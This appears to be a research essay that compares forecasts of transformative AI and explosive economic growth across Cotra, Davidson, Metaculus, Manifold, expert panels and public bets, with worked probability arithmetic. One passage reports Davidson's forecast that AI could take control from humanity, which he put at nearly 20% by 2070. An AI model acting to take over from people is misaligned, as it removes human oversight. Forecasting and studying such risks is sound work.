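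(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) = 3.05

She judged that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Cotra's top-ranked reason for revising her forecast was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the more capable model. If people needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up their work tenfold would cut the wait to one year. She still expected an explosion of technological progress in the end, but she was now forecasting the arrival of a system one step further removed from it.

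Some readers of the update doubted that step. One argued that both computing power and researchers' labor limit AI research, and that the recent gains Cotra cited on two difficult tests came mostly from applying known techniques on a massive scale. Another thought that automated tinkering with algorithms might speed up AI research without ever leading to automated science. If either is right, AI could meet Cotra's lower bar on schedule without producing the growth in her original definition.

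Part of the revision came from correcting an earlier estimate rather than from new AI systems. Cotra found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In her model, the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms each double about every two and a half years, and spending doubles about every two. Together these trends double affordable computation about 1.3 times a year, so a tenfold correction brings the dates forward by about two and a half years, perhaps a quarter of the move from 2050 to 2040.

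Cotra's new forecast also rose unevenly, from 35% by 2036 to 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. It therefore added an average of 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but only one point a year in the 2040s. Readers found this drop too steep. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so, so progress would slow if the boom ended without producing transformative AI. Her critics agreed that spending would slow at some point, but saw no reason to be so sure that this would happen around 2040.

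Her later forecasts are about different events:

| Forecast made | Event | Cotra's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Transformative AI, defined by a tenfold acceleration in growth | median about 2050 |
| August 2022 | Transformative AI, with automated AI research as the bar | median about 2040 |
| October 2025 | AI better than the best human experts at any remote work | early 2030s |
| 2026 | AI research parity | median early 2030 |
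| 2026 | AI production parity | median mid-2032 |
| 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | more likely than not within ten years |

The October 2025 estimate comes from an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. The two median dates appear in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Cotra defined parity in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026) as the point at which removing the AIs from a field would slow it more than removing all the people. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories and power plants. Self-sufficient AI could keep expanding its own population even if every human died. Cotra discussed it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

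None of the four later targets specifies a growth rate. Cotra warns that for someone with timelines of a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. The apparent twenty-year move from 2050 to 2030 therefore reflects both a revised forecast and a change in what is being forecast.

The change in what Cotra was forecasting can't explain all of the revision, though. Self-sufficient AI would have to run mines, factories and power plants with no human help, which is much harder than automating most machine learning research. Yet she now expects it by about 2036, earlier than her 2022 median for automating that research. Self-sufficiency is also the target in her recent forecasts closest to the growth rate she started with, since economic models produce explosive growth when machines can build more machines without human labor. But a population of AI systems could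 be self-sufficient and still grow slowly.

Cotra still thinks the consequences could be extreme. She told Wiblin there was a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. She did not put this claim in terms of output, but output in Roodman's series rose about 46,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and repeating that in 25 years would take growth of about 54% a year.

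### Davidson's change of question

Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100. Nearly all of it came from a 45% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 and a 60% chance that explosive growth would follow. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his model's median was three years.

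In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson also considered the automation of AI research alone, which would start earlier. He gave a 10% chance that the same passage takes less than a year, 30% that it takes less than three years and 70% that it takes less than ten. These figures neither raise nor lower the 30%, because a forecaster could accept all of them and still think the passage will begin in 2090, or that regulation will keep the resulting AI out of most businesses.

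In the 2023 interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson said AI able to take control from humanity was more likely to arrive by 2070 than he had thought a year earlier. He raised his probability that AI would take over by then from a bit above 10% to nearly 20%. Part of this increase came from his view that an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare, so it overstates the change in his view of AI progress.

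His 2021 formula shows what such a revision would do to a growth forecast. If the chance of sufficiently capable AI rose from 45% to 70% and nothing else changed, the chance of AI-driven explosive growth would rise from 27% to 42%:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

The 70% is only an illustration. Davidson's 2026 paper with Halperin and others derives the conditions under which automated research leads to explosive growth, but it doesn't give a probability for them that could replace his 60%. Over five years he moved from the chance of explosive growth to the speed of automation and then to the mathematics of the feedback loop. That sequence makes sense for a researcher, but it means he has given only one estimate of the chance of explosive growth.

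### Readings from the platforms

Questions on forecasting platforms keep the same wording, so their forecasts are easier to compare over time. The first four rows below are from Metaculus and the last two are from Manifold.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| A year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% (about autumn 2024) | 58% (October 2025) |
| Wait between AGI and a year of 25% growth | 3.43 years (about autumn 2024) | 3.36 years (October 2025) |
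| Output doubles in four years before 2050 | 34% (December 2024) | 43% (October 2025) |
| Date when output first passes 130% of its peak | March 2051 (about autumn 2024) | January 2055 (October 2025) |
| Output passes 130% of its peak before 2035 | 25% (2025) | 24% (February 2026) |
| Growth above 21% in some year this century | 28% (September 2025) | 58% (February 2026) |

The forecast for growth in the century's fastest year also hardly changed. It was 11.2% when 51 people had answered and 11.3% in August 2026, when 52 had.

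The forecasts in the third and fourth rows moved in opposite directions. The probability of a four-year doubling rose on WilliamKiely's question, while the forecast date for a 30% jump became almost four years later. If Metaculus users had generally come to expect faster growth, that date should have become earlier. With so few participants, neither the nine-point rise on the doubling question nor Manifold's rise from 28% to 58% is strong evidence of a change in opinion.

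The forecast may also have stayed at 57–58% because some forecasters did not revisit their answers. Metaculus had 174 forecasters on this question in October 2025, only nine more than in the earlier reading. The question is open from 2020 to 2061, and by default a forecast lapses after a tenth of that time, about four years. Some of the answers behind the 58% could therefore date from before ChatGPT.

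### What the panels repeated

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel first asked for forecasts of AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and repeated the question in spring 2026. Its scale ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

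Individual forecasts moved more than these averages show: 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Experts most often chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level both times, but the share choosing it grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and moved up to "technology of the century" in 2026.

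An expert could move from 7 to 8 on this scale without changing their growth forecast. The panel's example of level 8 is electricity, and in the interview with Wiblin, Cotra says skeptics like to point out that neither electricity nor computers nor the internet pushed growth in the leading economies above its usual 2%.

The repeated question is therefore no substitute for a repeated growth forecast. The panel's Wave 10 figures are for growth in 2050 in advanced and emerging economies, while the institute's earlier survey of economists covered five-year averages for the United States. Any difference between them could reflect the different countries, periods and respondents as well as a change of opinion.

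The institute put one growth question, on a 15% jump by 2100, to people from the same tournament twice within a few months. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' median barely changed and the experts' median fell, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT during the second survey. However, far more experts answered the second time.

### AI progress and ordinary output

The forecasters who revised their dates in 2026 mostly cited what AI systems could do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. New models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI finish software projects that would take people months when the results were easy to check. He still found AI's judgment poor and thought it was improving much more slowly than its other abilities.

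The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar change over three months. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the team's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved only slightly earlier. These revisions are easy to compare because the same people were forecasting the same event, but that event happens inside an AI company and is not defined by a growth rate.

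Faster growth in effective compute is another reason to revise the forecasts. Davidson's original interactive model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, another researcher's revision of the model, has it growing about 12-fold a year. The 10,000-fold increase in Davidson's model would take ten years at a steady 2.5-fold and under four at 12-fold. His median for that increase was already only three years because he allowed for rising investment and help from AI, so the faster growth wouldn't shorten it in proportion, though it would make the increase begin sooner.

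Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* similarly argues that most of the disputed assumptions in Cotra's 2020 report held up, but that its forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

The evidence from commercial use was more mixed. In 2022 Cotra counted the shortage of useful products built on language models as a reason for later dates. But at the end of 2024 she forecast that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach an annual rate of about $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion, as she recounted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She suspected that she had missed partly because her starting figure was too low. Her forecasts of test scores had been somewhat too high. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that, within weeks of making new forecasts for 2026, she thought the ones about software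 engineering were much too conservative.

There was no similar surprise in world output. The IMF's growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are both well within the normal range. Revenue of $30.5 billion is about 0.03% of world output, so AI companies could grow sevenfold in a year without visibly affecting the total.

Building data centers for AI could also raise output directly, but even a clear effect in the United States would add little to world output. If construction raised American GDP by 0.6% in a single year, world output would rise by only about 0.15%, since the United States produces roughly a quarter of the total.

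Imported chips don't count toward American GDP, but they count toward the GDP of the countries that make them, so the effect on world output would probably be somewhat larger than 0.15%. It would still be far too small to bring growth close to a 15% threshold.

A construction boom raises GDP whether or not the AI turns out to be useful, but in growth models, explosive growth comes from AI doing people's work. The ordinary rate of output growth is a reason to doubt that AI in 2026 was already doing enough of that work to transform the economy. It is much weaker evidence about AI that could replace most workers, which did not yet exist.

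Ordinary growth should lower a long-range forecast only a little. For example, suppose someone in 2024 gave a 15% chance to a 30% jump by 2043, including a 1% chance that it would happen before 2027. If no jump comes before 2027, the probability falls to (15 − 1)/(100 − 1), or 14.1%. News about AI could easily outweigh this reduction. Someone who had expected growth to pick up well before capable AI arrived would have to lower their forecast by more.

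### Whether capability forecasts moved more

It would be easy to conclude that people changed their minds about AI and not about economics. Changes in the odds put some of these revisions on a common scale:

| Forecast | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: transformative AI by 2036 (2020 to 2022) | 15% to 35% | 3.1 |
| Greenblatt: full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 (early 2026) | 15% to just under 30% | about 2 |
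| Metaculus: four-year doubling before 2050 (December 2024 to October 2025) | 34% to 43% | 1.4 |
| Metaculus: 30% growth given human-level AI (about autumn 2024 to October 2025) | 57% to 58% | 1.04 |

The pattern fits the claim, but the comparison is uneven. The two forecasts that changed most come from individuals who follow AI closely and wrote about their forecasts because they had changed them, while the one that changed least is a median that few people revisit. Cotra's forecast also isn't purely about capability, because she had defined transformative AI by its effect on growth and then lowered the threshold.

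How much a forecast should change also depends on its deadline. Good news about AI should sharply raise the chance of an event by a fixed date, such as 2028 or 2036. But the fifteen-year window in the Metaculus question starts only when human-level AI arrives, so forecasters have no reason to change their answer just because they expect it to arrive earlier.

A better test is whether unconditional growth forecasts rose enough. If people came to think capable AI was more likely to arrive in time, and didn't change their view of its effects, the probability they gave to fast growth by a fixed date should have risen in proportion. The probability of a four-year doubling rose by a quarter, as it would if the chance of timely AI went from 60% to 75%. But Manifold's price for a 30% jump before 2035 fell by a point, and Metaculus's forecast date for such a jump moved later. Either these forecasters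 had not become more optimistic about AI, or they had become more doubtful about the growth it would bring, but the forecasts don't show which.

The record therefore supports only part of the claim. Several well-informed people did substantially change their forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. The two direct measures of expected growth given AI, both from Metaculus, were almost flat for about a year. Neither Cotra nor Davidson has published such estimates from two different dates, which could show whether their views were equally stable. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide this comparison for its members by asking the Wave 10 growth questions again with the same AI scenarios.

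## How much of the disagreement comes from wording

Few forecasts of very fast growth are about exactly the same event, so differences in wording can make people who agree appear to disagree, or hide a real disagreement.

| Source | Date | Event | Region | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2020 | First year of 30% growth | World | 2043 | None | 50% |
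| Cotra | 2020 | Training transformative AI is affordable | Any | 2050 | None | 46% |
| Davidson | 2021 | Output per person grows over 30% a year for more than ten years | World | Starts before 2100 | None | about 30% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Output 15% above its peak | World | 2100 | None | 2.75% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Output 15% above its peak | World | 2100 | None | 19% |
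| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Widespread automation and explosive growth | World | 2100 | None | about 50% |
| Barnett and Sanders's stakes | 2023 | Output or energy use 30% above its peak | World | January 1, 2043 | None | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan's stakes | 2023 | Output 30% above its peak | World | January 1, 2043 | None | 20% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | Output 30% above its peak | World | Before 2043 | None | 45% |
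| Metaculus | September 2025 | Output 30% above its peak | World | January 1, 2043 | None | 15% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Output 30% above its peak | World | January 2055 | None | 50% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | A year of 30% growth | World | 15 years after the AI | Human-level AI | 58% |
| WilliamKiely | October 2025 | Output doubles in four years | World | 2050 | None | 43% |
| Economists | 2025–26 | Growth averages above 10% | US | 2045–49 | None | about 1% |
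| Economists | 2025–26 | Growth averages above 10% | US | 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | about 5% |
| MacAskill's and Moll's sides' stakes | August 2026 | Output per person 15% above its peak | US | End of 2033 | None | 20% |

### Events that include other events

Some of these forecasts can be compared despite their different wording, because one event implies the other. If output passes 130% of its peak before 2043, it has also passed 115% of its peak before 2100, so the first event can't be more likely than the second. Superforecasters gave the second a 2.75% chance. To be consistent, they could give the first, which would lose Caplan his bet with Barnett, a chance of roughly 2.75% at most. Metaculus users gave Caplan a 15% chance of losing.

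The two groups look closer together than they are because their questions are worded to cover different events. Suppose the superforecasters thought that half of all 15% jumps would reach 30%, and that a third of those would come before 2043. They would then give Caplan about a 0.5% chance of losing, a thirtieth of the Metaculus figure.

The tournament experts' 19% could be consistent with the 15% from Metaculus, but only if nearly four fifths of the experts' probability was for jumps that reach 30% and come before 2043.

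### Three invented paths

With other criteria, meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting another, so the same future can produce different answers. Suppose world output has just reached a record of 100, and growth is normally 3% a year. In a "one-year jump", output rises by 31% in a year, then growth returns to normal. In a "four-year boom", output grows by 19% a year for four years, then growth returns to normal. In a "steady decade", output grows by 7% a year for ten years.

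| Criterion | One-year jump | Four-year boom | Steady decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 15% above its peak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output 30% above its peak | Yes | No | No |
| Output doubles in four years | No, it rises 43% | Yes, it rises just over 100% | No, it rises 31% |
| Ten-year average above 6% | No, 5.5% | Yes, 9.1% | Yes, 7.0% |
| Output reaches four times its 2024 level by 2044 | No, 2.3 times | No, 3.2 times | No, 2.6 times |
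| Output after ten years | 171 | 239 | 197 |

The last criterion is the growth half of Karnofsky's bet with Caplan. The figures assume 3% growth in all other years from 2024 to 2044. None of the three paths would win Karnofsky the bet. Only the one-year jump meets the 30% threshold. After ten years, though, it leaves the world poorer than the steady decade, which meets none of the single-year criteria.

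Wording matters most for forecasters who expect modest or short booms. A forecaster who gives each of the three paths a 10% chance and ordinary growth 70% should answer 20% for a 15% jump, 10% for a 30% jump, 10% for a four-year doubling and 20% for the ten-year average. These answers differ by a factor of two only because of the wording. But a forecaster who expects either ordinary growth or a decade at more than 30% a year should give all the criteria the same probability, provided the boom starts early enough.

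Forecasts on Metaculus look more like the all-or-nothing case. On WilliamKiely's question, users give a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. For two other criteria, users forecast dates, and we can estimate a probability for the start of 2050 by drawing a straight line between the dates when the forecast reaches 25% and 50%. For a 30% jump, those dates were December 2035 and January 2055 as of October 2025, which gives about 43%. For a ten-year average above 6%, they were December 2037 and December 2052, which gives about 45%.

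The three criteria therefore get almost the same probability, even though no two of them give the same results for all three invented paths. Some of this similarity may be luck, since different people answered each question and the doubling forecast had been only 34% in December 2024. Still, the choice between these criteria doesn't seem to affect the forecasts much.

### One event and one deadline

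We can also hold the wording nearly fixed and compare the sources. All of these figures concern world output passing 130% of its earlier peak by 2043:

| Source | Date | People | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, on Caplan's bet | September 2025 | 43 | 15% |
| Barnett and Caplan's stakes | 2023 | 2 | 20% |
| Barnett and Sanders's stakes, with energy use as an alternative | 2023 | 2 | 20% |
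| Metaculus, on the date of the jump | October 2025 | 114 | about 34%, estimated |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 30 | 45% |

The 34% comes from the same straight line as the estimate for 2050. Manifold's probability for Caplan's bet is three times Metaculus's, and two groups of Metaculus users differ by a factor of more than two.

The different dates don't explain much of this disagreement. Metaculus users gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning in both December 2024 and September 2025. The middle half of the 2024 forecasts ran from 75% to 92%, so those users put the chance of a jump between 8% and 25%. Manifold's 45% is far outside that range.

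The remaining differences in wording don't explain the gap either. Manifold's rule, in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, requires the jump to be recorded before 2043, which should make a yes slightly less likely. The terms in Bet On It cancel Caplan's bet if either man dies, and some Metaculus users may have counted a cancelled bet as one that Caplan didn't win. If they gave cancellation a 10% chance, their 85% would imply less than a 6% chance of a jump:

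1 − 0.85/0.90 = 0.056

That would make the difference from Manifold even larger.

The energy clause in Sanders's bet is a difference in wording, but it probably changes the probability only slightly. If there were a 2% chance that energy use jumped but output didn't, the fair probability for a bet on output alone would be 18%.

Changing the deadline also has less effect than changing the website. A Manifold market with the same rule but a 2040 deadline stood at 36%, nine points below the 2043 version, while the gap between Manifold and Metaculus for 2043 is 30 points.

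The remaining possible explanations for the gap are who answered and how they were asked. Manifold's price came from 30 traders, and skeptics among them would have to wait until 2043 to be paid. The Metaculus question about Caplan's bet names Caplan, who is known for winning his bets and wins this one if growth stays ordinary. The question about the date begins "In which year will", which may lead people to assume that the jump will happen. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the format and how much from who answered.

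A third Metaculus question is about growth in the century's fastest year. Its forecast implies less than a 25% chance of a year with 30% growth by 2100, which is lower than the 34% estimate for 2043 despite the later deadline.

### The chance of the AI and the chance of the growth

Ignoring the chance of fast growth without AI, an unconditional forecast of fast growth is the chance that capable AI arrives in time multiplied by the chance of fast growth if it does. Few sources give both parts, but dividing one published figure by another often gives a rough value for the missing one. The table marks which figures the forecasters stated and which are inferred.

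| Source | Capable AI | Growth given the AI | Growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, by 2100 | 45% by 2080, stated | 60%, inferred | 27%, stated |
| Superforecasters, by 2070 | 13%, stated | 29%, inferred | 3.8%, stated |
| Tournament experts, by 2070 | 25%, stated | 64%, inferred | 16%, stated |
| Metaculus, by 2043 | 26%, inferred | 58%, stated | 15%, stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, by 2100 | 77%, inferred | 65%, borrowed from Besiroglu's debate with Clancy | about 50%, stated |
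| Economists, US growth above 10% | 14% by 2030, stated | 5%, stated | about 1%, stated |

The superforecasters' and experts' figures come from the follow-up survey reported by Hadshar. Each row defines the AI and the growth differently, so only large differences between rows mean much. Davidson's overall figure is about seven times the superforecasters', even though his growth criterion is much stricter. He thought capable AI was about 3.5 times as likely as they did, and growth given that AI about twice as likely. But his deadline is thirty years later, which accounts for some of the difference.

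The inferred figures can also be misleading. Davidson's steps imply 60%, but he would have given 75% if asked directly. Using 75% would raise his overall figure from 27% to 34%.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists' 14% is the chance they gave that a panel of experts would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to AI in 2030. It is not the chance that AI of that kind will exist in time to affect growth in the late 2040s. Someone who expects it in 2035 could give the rapid scenario almost no chance and still expect that effect on growth.

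The economists' overall figure is low mainly because they give fast growth only a 5% chance even if AI progress is rapid. With that 5%, raising the chance of rapid AI from 14% to 28% would add only 0.7 percentage points to the overall figure, whereas with Metaculus's 58% it would add about 8. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance had only slightly higher overall growth forecasts. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Both results fit the survey's variance decomposition, which attributed most of the disagreement to different views of AI's economic effects.

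Even researchers sometimes misreport what a published probability covers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% as the chance of explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human labor, but it is their probability that both the automation and the growth happen. If 50% were the conditional figure and automation had a 77% chance, the probability of both would be about 38%.

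Davidson presents Cotra's estimate of about 80% by 2100 as the chance of AI that drives world growth of 20–30% a year, but elsewhere he uses the same figure for the chance of human-level AI. If it is only the chance of human-level AI, multiplying it by his own 60% chance that such AI would lead to such growth gives an overall probability of about 48%.

### Whether 58% and a few percent can both be right

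A forecaster could accept both the 58% given human-level AI and the superforecasters' 2.75% overall, but only by thinking such AI very unlikely to arrive in time:

0.0275/0.58 = 0.047

The superforecasters themselves can't take this way out, because they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. A fifteen-year window starting in 2070 ends in 2085, well before their 2100 deadline. If they accepted the 58%, their chance of fast growth by 2100 would be at least 7.5%:

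0.13 × 0.58 = 0.075

It should be even higher, because AGI might arrive after 2070 and a 15% jump is easier to reach than a 30% one. Superforecasters and Metaculus users therefore disagree about what happens after AGI arrives, unless they mean very different systems by "AGI". The 13% and 2.75% are medians, but the difference seems too large for that to matter.

The 58% is much easier to reconcile with the 15% for Caplan's bet. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by April 2031 and a 50% chance by May 2042, according to a forecast listed beside WilliamKiely's question. If we treat this AI as human-level and assume that only AI arriving by April 2031 can produce a jump before 2043, the result is almost exactly 15%:

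0.25 × 0.58 = 0.145

This assumes that growth follows the AI by about twelve years, which is possible within the fifteen-year window. If four years were enough, AI would have to arrive by the start of 2039. Linear interpolation between the two dates puts the chance of that at 42%, and the chance of a jump rises to about 24%.

The 34% estimate from the question about the date is harder to reconcile with these figures, which would give only about 29% by 2043 even if every jump in growth came as soon as the AI arrived. The other five percentage points would have to come from growth without transformative AI, a different idea of what such AI is, or different forecasters.

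According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page, by February 2026 the median for transformative AI had moved two years earlier, to May 2040, while the median for a 30% jump had moved almost five years later, to October 2059. The gap grew from about 13 years to 19. This suggests that Metaculus users had become more doubtful about the growth that would follow the AI, although a few people changing or withdrawing their forecasts could also have widened the gap.

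Another Metaculus forecast, listed beside Matthew_Barnett's question, had a median of 6.01% in June 2026 for world growth "five years after AGI". If this is average growth over those five years, half of the probability is on averages below 6%. A year of 30% growth and four of 3% average about 8%, so an average below 6% almost rules out a 30% year unless output falls in another year. A 58% chance of a boom within fifteen years is therefore compatible with this forecast only if at least eight percentage points come from booms that start more than five years after AGI.

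### Figures that cannot be compared

The economists' median of 3.5% for US growth, given rapid AI progress, can't be converted into a figure comparable with the experts' 19% probability of a jump in world output, because a median doesn't show how likely extreme growth is. The economists' 80% interval in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ends at 7%, so it doesn't show how likely they think 15% growth is either, even in the United States.

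The 20% implied by *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* and the 15% from Metaculus are probabilities of two events that can each happen without the other. American output per person could rise by 15% in 2031 without world output ever jumping by 30%, or world output could jump by 30% in 2040, seven years after MacAskill's side had lost its bet.

The Metaculus forecast of 57% is the probability that a four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling. It concerns the order of the two events, so it can't be compared with the probability that either one happens.

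The stakes in Karnofsky's bet imply a 17% chance that he wins, but that figure isn't comparable with any forecast of growth alone, because under the terms Caplan published, Karnofsky also wins if world output halves. Someone who thought a fourfold rise impossible but gave a halving a 20% chance should still take Karnofsky's side.
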